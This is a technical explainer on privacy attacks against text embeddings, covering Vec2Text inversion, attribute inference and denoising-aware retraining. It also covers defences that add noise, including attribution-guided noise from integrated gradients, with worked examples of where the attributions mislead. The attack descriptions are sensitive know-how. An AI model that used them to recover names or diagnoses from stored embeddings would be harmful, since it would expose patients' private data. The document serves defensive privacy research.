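# Integrated gradients and sensitive embedding dimensions: locating them and guiding noise with attribution scores

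## Why embeddings leak and how noise protects them

An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can search, group and compare documents by arithmetic. Attackers can recover names, diseases and sometimes whole sentences from embeddings, yet many organisations store them in place of the text itself, partly because they believe an outsider can't learn anything from several hundred decimals. The usual defence adds random noise to every number. A more selective proposal is to use an attribution method, such as integrated gradients, to score how much each number contributes to exposing a sensitive word, then add most of the noise where the scores are high. Whether this works depends on which numbers carry the sensitive information and whether the scores correctly identify those numbers.

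### Token embeddings and sentence embeddings

An embedding model is a function φ that turns a text x into a vector φ(x) of n numbers, called an embedding. Each number is one dimension. For GTR-base, an open model used in many of the experiments, n is 768. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it is 1,536.

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its input layer looks up a vector for each one, called a token embedding. Later layers mix in context, so the vector for "cold" differs between a weather report and a doctor's note. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole passage. Developers typically produce it by pooling the context-adjusted token vectors (averaging them, for instance) and training the model to place related passages close together. *ctELM* (2026) sketches the history of this approach.

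The search for sensitive dimensions differs between token and sentence embeddings. With token embeddings, a defender knows roughly which vectors represent the patient's name, although one word may take up several vectors. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "Amoxicillin" into "Am", "oxic" and "illin". In a sentence embedding, the same 768 numbers represent the name, the drug and everything else in the text.

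A search database holds sentence embeddings. The system embeds every document in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). When an outside company hosts the database, the data owner might send it only the vectors. The adversary is the host or anyone who steals the vectors from it.

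### Inversion and attribute inference

In one version of MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care notes, researchers replaced the removed names with invented ones. One line names Rhona Arntson and records that the "infant remains orally intubated". Suppose the hospital stores only this line's embedding.

Embedding inversion means trying to rebuild the text from that vector. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) did this for the same line. They recovered the name "Rhona Arpson", with the surname misspelt, and the words "infant remains intubated orally", which keep the medical fact intact.

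Attribute inference requires less than inversion does. The adversary lists candidates, such as "intubated", "pneumonia" and "hip fracture", embeds each one, and picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the stored vector. This takes no training data and no readable reconstruction, so it can succeed where inversion produces gibberish. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested it on sentence embeddings of short biographies in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*. They identified nationality and occupation correctly about 95% of the time each, and birth date 74% of the time. On emergency-room triage notes, accuracy was much lower, at 43% for blood pressure. Lyu and colleagues instead attacked token-level vectors, the kind that computers exchange when they share the work of running one language model. Their best result was picking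 the right drug from ten candidates in 99.7% of medical records, compared with 10% for guessing. An earlier layer of the same model gave 66%.

### What Vec2Text recovered

The best-known inversion attack is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model makes a first guess at the text, and the attacker embeds that guess with the same embedding model that produced the target vector. A second model, the corrector, takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess. The attacker then repeats the embedding and correction steps with the new guess. In one example, a sentence about a German painter, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and the fourth round matched the original exactly, including the punctuation.

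Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly, but under favourable conditions. The embeddings came from GTR-base, the inputs were Wikipedia passages like those in the training data, and the attack used fifty rounds of correction and a search that tracked several candidate texts at once. Without that search it recovered 41%, and its first guess alone never matched the input. On OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the full attack recovered 61% of 32-token passages and 8% of passages about 81 tokens long.

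Exact recovery is too strict a test for privacy, though. Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of the clinical notes word for word, yet it recovered 89% of patients' full names.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and got 94% where the original had 92%. They used the published model weights, so they confirmed that the released attack performs as described, but not that it can be rebuilt from scratch. The attack worked best on texts of the length it trained on and weakened on several unfamiliar collections. On a biomedical one, the BLEU score (word-sequence overlap with the original, from 0 to 100) was 8.6, against 22.8 in the original report. The largest discrepancy was on 32-token OpenAI inputs, with 4.8% exact recovery against 60.9%. This is weaker evidence against the original result, because Morris and colleagues never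 released the model for that length and the replication had to use one for 128-token texts. One extension made the attack look more threatening. With no special training, it recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, so embeddings evidently hold spelling as well as meaning.

Newer embedding models still leak text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against current commercial models and recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts from text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, with at most five rounds of correction. The same setup recovered 14.8% from GTR-base. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and were not clinical notes. Many such prompts use stock phrasing, and the study had no control that ran the attack without the target embedding, so some matches may come more from good guessing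 than from leakage.

Attackers also need less preparation than in 2023. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) surveys several successors to Vec2Text, including two that train no inversion model. Every attack in the survey still needs either query access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise, scaled by a factor λ, to each dimension of GTR-base embeddings and measured search quality with NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell from 0.302 to 0.296, while the attack's BLEU score fell from 80 to 10. At λ = 0.1, both were close to zero.

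The useful range of noise is narrow. In a 768-dimensional vector of length 1, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.036. Noise of 0.01 per coordinate moves the vector by about 0.28, which blurs fine detail but mostly leaves its nearest neighbours unchanged. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate moves it by about 2.8, nearly three times its own length.

The result makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack was trained only on clean embeddings. An adversary who expects noise can train the attack on noisy embeddings, as in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026).

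BLEU is also a poor guide to privacy, since a garbled reconstruction may still contain the diagnosis. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, instead measure leakage, the share of the sensitive words in a set of texts that appear in the attacker's reconstructions. With unprotected embeddings of MIMIC-III notes, leakage was 88% for words giving the patient's sex, 83% for symptoms and 70% for diseases. Utility is how well the noisy embedding still works for its task, such as retrieval or judging how similar two sentences are. More noise lowers both leakage and utility, so one defence is better than another if it leaks less at the same utility.

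### What differential privacy promises

Leakage depends on the attack one happens to test. Differential privacy offers a promise that holds against any attack, by limiting what the released vector can reveal about the input. In the local version, the data owner adds the noise before handing anything over. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every set O of possible outputs,

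Pr(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ exp(ε) · Pr(M(x′) ∈ O).

Any output the adversary sees is at most exp(ε) times as likely under one input as under any other, where ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, exp(ε) is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

For text this is a harsh demand. The noisy vector of the intubation note would have to be almost as likely to have come from a cake recipe, and a vector that meets that standard is of little use for search. Metric local differential privacy relaxes the demand by bringing in a distance d between inputs:

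Pr(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr(M(x′) ∈ O).

Inputs close together must stay hard to tell apart, but distant ones may be easy to distinguish. The protection a given ε provides therefore depends on the distance between inputs. With ε = 10 and distance measured between embeddings, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most about 2.7 for two texts at distance 0.1, which is real protection. At distance 1 the limit is about 22,000, which is practically no protection.

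The standard way to meet this definition is the generalized Laplace mechanism. It releases φ(x) + z, where the noise vector z has probability density

f(z) ∝ exp(−ε‖z‖),

and ‖z‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of z. The proof is short. For any output y, the ratio of the densities under two inputs is exp(ε‖y − φ(x′)‖ − ε‖y − φ(x)‖), and by the triangle inequality the exponent cannot exceed ε‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. The density depends only on the length of z and not on its direction, so the noise is isotropic: on average, every dimension gets the same amount.

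Tsai and colleagues tested this mechanism on the STS12 benchmark by attacking GTR-base embeddings with Vec2Text. They measured utility as the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human scores, times 100.

| Privacy budget ε | Leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| 40 | 48.5 | 74.0 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 29.3 |

Reducing leakage from 60% to 38% lowers utility by less than two points. Reducing it to 22% lowers utility by nearly fourteen points, and reducing it to 7% lowers utility by 45. A selective defence has to lose less utility than this at the same level of leakage.

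It seems safest to treat the ε values as labels for weaker and stronger noise, and not to plug them into the guarantee. The noise has a random direction and a length drawn from a gamma distribution with mean n/ε, which is about 77 for 768 dimensions and ε = 10. Yet in the test by Morris and colleagues, Gaussian noise of length 2.8 was enough to destroy retrieval with the same embedding model. Either the vectors in the two experiments had very different scales, or the code behind the table scales its noise in a way the formula does not show.

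### The two claims behind selective noise

Isotropic noise is wasteful if most dimensions have no bearing on the secret. The average noise length n/ε grows with the number of dimensions, so Laplace noise on 77 of the 768 would be a tenth as long at the same ε. Tsai and colleagues built their defence, SPARSE, on the hope of a saving of this kind. The hope combines two claims that are easy to run together:

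- Concentration: the information an attacker needs about a sensitive word sits in a small share of the embedding's dimensions.
- Location: attribution scores pick out those dimensions.

If the sensitive information is not concentrated in a few dimensions, even perfect attribution scores don't help. For example, the fact that the infant is intubated might leave traces in 400 dimensions, any fifty of which are enough to recover it. Adding noise to fifty dimensions leaves 350 for the attacker to read, and adding it to all 400 is close to adding isotropic noise. The information could even lie along a single direction, that is, one weighted combination of dimensions, and still involve all 768 of them.

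Now suppose the sensitive information is concentrated in forty dimensions, but the attribution scores are highest for forty others. If the total amount of noise is fixed, adding more to the wrong dimensions leaves less for the right ones. The sensitive information then has less protection than isotropic noise would have given it.

Even if both claims are true, adding noise to the sensitive dimensions could make the embeddings less useful. In a hospital search engine that ranks notes by disease, the dimensions that reveal the disease may also be the ones used to rank the notes.

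Tsai and colleagues ran a pilot test of whether sensitive information is concentrated in some dimensions. They embedded sentences with and without their sensitive words and recorded the largest change in each dimension. The change averaged 0.04 in the top tenth of dimensions and almost zero in the bottom tenth. Dimensions therefore respond unequally, but the top and bottom of nearly any ranking will differ, and the test doesn't show whether an attack could still succeed without the top tenth. Testing that would require deleting those dimensions and training a new attack on the rest. That experiment doesn't depend on any particular attribution method, but whether attribution scores locate the sensitive dimensions has to be tested separately for each way of computing the scores.

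## How integrated gradients scores the dimensions of an embedding

An attribution method divides one output of a model among the model's inputs. Suppose an attack model takes the embedding of the intubation note as input and assigns "intubated" a probability of 0.95. The method splits that probability, or the part of it above some starting level, into 768 attribution scores, one per dimension. Integrated gradients (IG) is a widely used attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to explain image, text and chemistry models, without privacy in mind.

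### The formula and its approximation

IG needs a target function F, which turns an embedding into a single number, and a baseline e′, a reference embedding that stands for the absence of information. The score of dimension i of an embedding e is

IGᵢ(e) = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα.

The partial derivative ∂F/∂eᵢ is the rate at which F changes when only dimension i changes. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point e′ + α(e − e′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the embedding. The integral is the average of this derivative along that line, and the factor in front is how much dimension i changes from the baseline to the embedding.

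The gradient at the embedding itself can understate a dimension's importance because F may have levelled off there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Slope times input gives the feature a score of 0.034, while IG gives it the full 0.993. The output of a successful attack model has often levelled off in the same way. Once the model assigns a word a probability of 99%, small changes to the embedding barely move that probability, and the plain gradient makes every dimension look unimportant.

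In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose the target function F, for example the attack model's probability for "intubated".
2. Choose the baseline e′, often the zero vector.
3. Choose a number of steps m, and place m evenly spaced points on the line, at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.
4. Compute the gradient of F at each point, add up the m gradients and divide by m.
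5. Multiply each dimension's average gradient by eᵢ − e′ᵢ.
6. Add up all the scores and compare the total with F(e) − F(e′). If the two differ by more than a few percent, increase m and repeat.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output is highly nonlinear. Each sensitive word has its own target function, so a note with three sensitive words needs three runs.

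### A four-dimensional example

In a four-dimensional example, the target function is F(e) = e₁·e₂ + 2·e₃, which ignores e₄. At the embedding (2, 1, 0.5, 1), F is 3. With a zero baseline, the line from baseline to embedding is (2α, α, 0.5α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient for dimension 1 is e₂, which equals α on this line and averages ½. Dimension 1 changes by 2, so its score is ½ × 2 = 1. The gradient for dimension 2 is e₁, which averages 1, and the dimension changes by 1, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1. Dimension 3 has a constant gradient of 2 and changes by 0.5, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Dimension 4 has a gradient of 0, so its score is 0.

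| Method | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the embedding × embedding | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| IG, baseline (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The IG rows show exact values. With four interpolation steps, the sum in steps 3 to 5 gives 1.25, 1.25, 1 and 0. These add up to 3.5, which is 17% too high. With twenty interpolation steps, the total is 3.1.

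The last row uses the baseline (2, 0, 0, 0), where F is also zero. Dimension 1 now has the same value in the baseline and the embedding, so its score falls to zero and dimension 2's score rises by the same amount. But F depends on dimension 1 as much as before, because setting e₁ to zero in the embedding would still lower F from 3 to 1. Both sets of scores add up to 3, so the check in step 6 can reveal a bad approximation but not a bad baseline. A defender who spread noise according to the last row would leave dimension 1 almost unprotected.

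### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have. Four of them matter most here.

*Completeness* means the scores add up to F(e) − F(e′). Adding (eᵢ − e′ᵢ)·∂F/∂eᵢ over all dimensions gives the rate at which F changes along the line, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that rate gives the total change.

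*Sensitivity* means that if the embedding and the baseline differ in only one dimension, and F differs between them, that dimension gets a non-zero score. This property is narrower than its name suggests, and it doesn't prevent dimension 1 from scoring zero in the last row of the table.

*Dummy* means that a dimension scores zero if F does not depend on it, like e₄ in the example. The converse is false, because dimension 1 also scores zero even though F depends on it.

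*Implementation invariance* means that two models that compute the same function get identical scores, even if their internals differ. But two attack models with the same accuracy usually compute different functions, so the axiom doesn't imply that their scores agree.

The 2017 paper also argued that these properties leave almost no alternative to IG. Path methods integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, which need not be straight. The paper claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores). Among path methods, only IG always gives equal scores to two dimensions with interchangeable roles and equal values.

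Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The claim rests on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't suit neural networks, whose output can fall as well as rise. They repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative scores when moving any dimension from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers F. The repaired theorem still allows any average over paths on which each dimension moves in only one direction, which is a large family.

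IG is unique under stricter conditions. For example, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that IG is the only one-directional path method that treats interchangeable dimensions equally and is unaffected by a change in a dimension's units or zero point. How much this matters depends on how compelling one finds the axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from their baseline to their actual values, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

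These theorems take F and the baseline as given and address how to divide F(e) − F(e′) among the dimensions. That difference depends on the information that one model uses, not on everything the embedding encodes.

### Choosing the target function

An embedding's IG scores depend on the target function. Suppose a search engine ranks the four-dimensional embedding by its dot product with a query vector q = (0, 1, 0, 3). With a zero baseline, the IG score of each dimension is qᵢ·eᵢ, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 3. Dimension 4, which the earlier function ignored, has the highest score. If the earlier function were an attack model, a defender could add plenty of noise to dimension 3 without changing this dot product, and should add none to dimension 4. A downstream classifier, such as one that sorts notes by hospital ward, would give another set of scores.

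The obvious target for locating sensitive dimensions is the output of an attack model. Tsai and colleagues use this target in SPARSE-WB, a variant of their defence in which the defender has full access to the attack model. For each sensitive word, they apply IG to the model's output with the embedding as input. Some attacks have a better-defined output than others. MLC, one of the three attacks in their study, is a small network that predicts from the embedding whether a given word occurs in the text, so it gives one probability per word. Vec2Text writes a whole passage over several rounds, so getting a single number from it requires choosing which round to use and whether to take the word's probability at one position or over the whole text.

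The scores also depend on whether F is a probability or the raw score (the logit) that the model converts into one. If the value 3 in the example is a logit, the probability goes from 0.5 at the zero baseline to 0.95 at the embedding, and the IG scores for the probability are about 0.14, 0.14, 0.18 and 0. The first three dimensions tied under the logit, but dimension 3 now scores highest because a given rise in the logit moves the probability most near the start of the path, where the logit's gradient is already at its full value for dimension 3 and almost zero for dimensions 1 and 2.

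Attribution scores for cosine similarity don't converge when the baseline is zero. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so it is constant along the line from zero to the embedding and undefined at zero. Its gradient grows without limit near zero, so increasing the number of steps from 20 to 300 makes each approximate score about 75% larger. The same thing happens with any attack model that first rescales its input to length 1. A non-zero baseline avoids the problem, provided the line from the baseline to the embedding doesn't pass through zero.

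### Keeping one score per dimension

Most users of IG on text want to know which words drove a prediction, so they apply IG to the token embeddings at a model's input and add up the scores within each word, without looking at single dimensions. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) describes this as the standard procedure. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead takes the length of the vector of scores, which is never negative. The two methods can give very different results. For example, a word whose dimensions score +0.9 and −0.8 has a sum of 0.1 and a length of about 1.2.

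A noise defence for a stored sentence embedding applies IG at a later stage, where the input to F is the finished embedding. The defender keeps all 768 scores because each one is meant to set the noise for its own dimension. Without summing the scores within a word, random errors no longer partly cancel. Nobody can check the scores by eye either, because readers have no expectations about a single dimension as they do about words. When Sundararajan and colleagues attributed a German translation to its English source, for example, "und" drew mostly on "and", as a reader would expect. Tests of IG on text also tend to work at word level, by masking high-scoring words or asking people to rank highlighted sentences, so good results are only weak evidence that the score of a single dimension is reliable.

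A negative score means that moving the dimension from its baseline value to its actual value lowered the attack model's output. Variance cannot be negative, so a defender who uses the scores to set noise variance needs a rule for handling negative scores. Setting them to zero leaves those dimensions with little noise, on the reasoning that they already work against the attack. Taking absolute values treats them as being as sensitive as dimensions with positive scores of the same magnitude. The second option seems safer because a dimension that reliably lowers the output is still informative, and an attacker who trains a new model can exploit it.

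The choice has large effects when the defender averages scores over many texts. If F is linear with weight wᵢ on dimension i, the score with a zero baseline is wᵢ·eᵢ. A dimension that is positive in half the texts and negative in the other half has a signed average near zero, however large its weight. Averaging absolute values keeps it high on the list. Either average gives one set of scores for the whole collection and misses any dimension that matters for only a few texts. Scoring each text separately avoids this, but those scores are computed from the private text.

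### Baselines for text

A black image is a plausible baseline for image inputs, but text has no equally obvious blank input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector would represent the least important input. They acknowledged that it corresponds to no valid input.

Later work often uses the embedding of a special token instead, either the padding token, which fills out short inputs, or the mask token, which hides a word. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token with a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words at every position, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models that predict the next word aren't trained this way, and the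 paper argues that zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs for them rather than neutral ones.

Neither token has a direct counterpart when the input to F is a finished sentence embedding. The baseline can still be the zero vector, the average embedding of a collection, or the embedding of the same text without the sensitive word. With the last option, the scores would add up to the change in the attack model's output caused by that word, which is close to what a defender wants to know. However, like dimension 1 in the example, any dimension with the same value in both versions would score zero, even if the attack model relies on it in combination with others.

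Scores can differ greatly between baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study in which, for the same model and input, a zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features scores of opposite sign. They don't regard this as a defect, since choosing a different baseline means asking a different question, but they object to presenting one set of scores as canonical.

Averaging over several baselines makes the scores depend less on any one baseline, but it also changes what the scores mean. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. The scores then sum to F at the input minus the average of F over those baselines. If the baselines are spread evenly along the line in the four-dimensional example, the scores are 0.67, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 1.83. Dimension 3 drops from a tie for first place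 to third because the method gives more weight to gradients near the input.

### Paths through points that are not text

Even with sensible endpoints, the line between them passes through points unlike the model's training inputs. For example, the midpoint between the token embeddings for "good" and the padding token is not the embedding of any word. Sentence embeddings have a similar problem. If an embedding model produces only vectors of length 1, every point between zero and such a vector is too short to be the embedding of any text. An attack model is not trained on those points, yet its gradients there count as much as its gradients near real embeddings.

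Discretized IG, an early response by Sanyal and Ren, replaces the straight line with a path that bends from word to word. The method starts at the input word, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary as an anchor, and adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that lies outside the range between the word and the baseline. It then repeats the search from the anchor. Each coordinate still moves in one direction along the path, so completeness holds.

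In tests with three language models on three collections of film reviews, the method did better than ordinary IG in eight of the nine combinations. With DistilBERT on the SST2 collection, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. Masking the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the log-probability of the model's prediction by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for IG, so the new scores were better at finding words that mattered to the model. It is less clear that proximity to real words caused the improvement, because the correlation between that distance and the drop in log-probability averaged only 0.32 across the nine combinations. On the IMDB collection, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary produced about 90% of the improvement, so the search for neighbours contributed little there.

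Adding steps to ordinary IG shrinks the gap between the scores' total and F(e) − F(e′), but adding anchors to discretized IG lengthens the path and widens the gap. To reduce the error, Sanyal and Ren had to insert midpoints between existing points, which cut it from 4.9% to 1.9%. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) stays closer to the original line by marking evenly spaced points on it and then looking for real words near each one.

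Evidence conflicts on how much off-data paths matter in large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* compares one of its gradient scores with a version integrated from a zero baseline, and concludes that the integrated version performs poorly because much of the path lies far from anything the model normally processes. But *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find influential tokens and steer a model's behaviour, reports that IG gave more reliable attributions than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The two studies had different aims and compared IG with different methods, so both results may well be right. Neither tested the scores of single dimensions.

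Researchers have proposed many other paths. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several, including Guided IG, which moves first along features with small gradients, and Manifold IG, which follows a curved surface that a generative model has learned from data. Most of this work concerns images. Discrete data are harder to handle because there may be no smooth surface to follow. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes this point about genetic data and routes its paths through observed cases. Sentence embeddings have no fixed vocabulary from which discretized IG could take its anchors, but a path could similarly run through the embeddings of real sentences.

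### Gradient noise

In deep networks, gradients can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points. Averaging them along a path removes only part of the fluctuation, so a tiny change in the input can still change the scores a great deal. A defender needs stable scores, because two nearly identical notes should not get very different noise.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address this by never using the raw gradient as a score. At each step along the path, their method gives dimension i the weight

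wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for dimension i and τ is a temperature that the user sets. It then divides the change in F over that step according to the weights. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, which suppresses noise but also blurs real differences. A low one concentrates them on the largest gradients.

On image models, the method was much more stable than IG, but how much more depends on the measure. For ViT-Base, small random changes to the image shifted the method's scores by at most 0.0003 and IG's by up to 0.47, more than 1,500 times as much. On a measure that accounts for the overall size of the scores, the method was about four times as stable. In tests that removed or restored high-scoring pixels, it performed about as well as the best alternative.

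Using this method to guide noise would add noise to dimensions that F ignores, a problem that image tests don't reveal. The weight wᵢ is positive even when gᵢ is zero, so the method violates the dummy axiom. With τ = 3, which worked well on images, the four-dimensional example gets scores of about 0.44, 0.72, 1.46 and 0.38, although F ignores the last dimension, e₄. A lower temperature reduces e₄'s share but doesn't eliminate it, and in an embedding with hundreds of unused dimensions, these shares could add up to a lot of wasted noise.

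The method also discards the sign of each gradient and keeps only the sign of the change in F. When Myana and colleagues restored the gradient's sign, scores matched the outlines of objects more closely, because contributions that kept changing direction cancelled out. However, stability and performance on the pixel tests got worse. Here too, neither way of handling signs is neutral, because cancelling opposed contributions hides features to which the model responds.

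### What a study needs to report

With so many choices, saying that a study "used integrated gradients" doesn't identify a set of scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attribution. Three items specify the question: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature and whether scores are signed or absolute, and the baseline. Four specify the method: how it represents a missing feature, the path and number of steps, which axioms hold, and the approximation error. The remaining three concern evidence: authors should check that randomising the model's weights changes the scores, report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and list the known failures that could apply. The checklist has no official standing.

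By comparison, the description of SPARSE-WB is thin. Tsai and colleagues name the method, the input and, in general terms, the output. They don't give a baseline, the number of steps or a rule for negative scores, so another team could follow the description faithfully and still add noise to different dimensions. The only check they report on the scores is how well the resulting defence performs.

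## What attribution scores cannot show about where information lies

An embedding dimension encodes a private fact if an adversary could recover the fact from it. A model uses that encoding if its output depends on it. IG measures use, not encoding, and only for one target function at a time. A defender deciding where to add noise needs to know which dimensions encode the fact, because an adversary whose attack model stops working can train another.

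### Encoded but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can encode information without using it for its predictions. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the vectors that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer. One probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed this information from the vectors and measured BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before the removal and 94.2% after it. The word-prediction layer therefore did not rely on the phrase boundaries encoded in the vectors.

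Removing part-of-speech information, by contrast, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties studied, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it reduced accuracy. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can easily read a property that the model doesn't use.

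In a noise defence, the attack model has the same limitation as BERT's word-prediction layer. Even if it recovers "intubated" every time, this shows only that one part of the embedding is enough to reveal that fact, and other parts may be enough too.

### A second copy of the secret

Suppose a secret bit s is +1 if the patient is intubated and −1 if not. In a four-dimensional embedding, dimensions 1 and 2 both equal s, and the other two hold unrelated content. The attack model computes F(e) = e₁ and predicts "intubated" when the result is positive, so it is always right. With a zero baseline, the IG scores for an intubated patient are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Dimension 2 scores zero even though it equals s. IG is working as intended, because F does not depend on dimension 2 and the dummy axiom therefore requires a score of zero.

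The defender adds Gaussian noise with variances that sum to 9 and follows the scores by putting all of it on dimension 1. The attack model's accuracy drops to 63%. The adversary then trains a new attack model on noisy embeddings, which learns to use dimension 2 and reaches 100% accuracy.

| Where the noise goes | Original attack | Best retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| All on dimension 1, as the scores suggest | 63% | 100% |
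| Equally on all four dimensions | 75% | 83% |
| One random number, added to both dimensions 1 and 2 | 68% | 68% |

A defender who tests only the original attack would choose the first row, which offers no protection against the retrained attack. Isotropic noise does better because some of it reaches the second copy. The last row is better still, but it requires knowing that both copies exist.

An attack model that computes (e₁ + e₂)/2 gives the same output on every clean embedding but has different IG scores, 0.5 and 0.5. These scores are equal because the function weights the two dimensions equally, which a trained model need not do.

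Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no importance ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. For two interchangeable features, retraining with a new random seed can reverse the order half the time. The ratio between their scores depends on the model. With gradient-boosted decision trees, the favoured feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation, or about five times at ρ = 0.9. With Lasso, a linear model whose training pushes weights to zero, the ratio is infinite. With neural networks, it depends on the initial weights. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, though these experiments centred on tabular data and decision trees, not text embeddings.

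They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 independently trained models, which cut reversals to below 1% and gives interchangeable features tied scores. In the example, if half the attack models used each copy, the defender would split the noise between dimensions 1 and 2 and limit the best retrained attack to 75%. But averaging helps only if some of the models use dimension 2. If dimension 2 held a slightly fainter copy of the secret, every model might rely on dimension 1, and the average score of dimension 2 would stay near zero. Only removal tests can determine whether real embeddings hold such copies.

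### Dimensions that matter only in combination

A dimension can also score high while revealing nothing about the secret on its own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a case that fits embeddings well. Let e₁ = s + n and e₂ = n, where s is the secret and n is some unrelated quantity, such as the length of the note. The best attack computes e₁ − e₂, which equals s. If s = 1 and n = 2, the IG scores with a zero baseline are 3 and −2, yet an attacker who saw only dimension 2, which statisticians call a suppressor, would learn nothing about s. Keeping only the top-scoring dimensions doesn't reliably exclude suppressors, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative dimension.

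For a noise defence, this is only partly a mistake. Noise on dimension 2 lowers the attacker's accuracy because it stops the attacker from cancelling n. But at most it leaves the attacker with dimension 1 alone, which still contains s. Noise on dimension 1 has no such limit, and the defender can't tell from the sizes of the two scores which dimension contains s.

Wilming and colleagues found that several methods that also use the statistics of the data avoid this error. The simplest of these methods scores each dimension by its covariance with the model's output. The scores are 1 and 0 in the suppressor example, and 1 and 1 in the redundancy example, where dimension 2 rises and falls with F even though F does not depend on it. In both examples, covariance comes closer than IG to locating what the embedding encodes.

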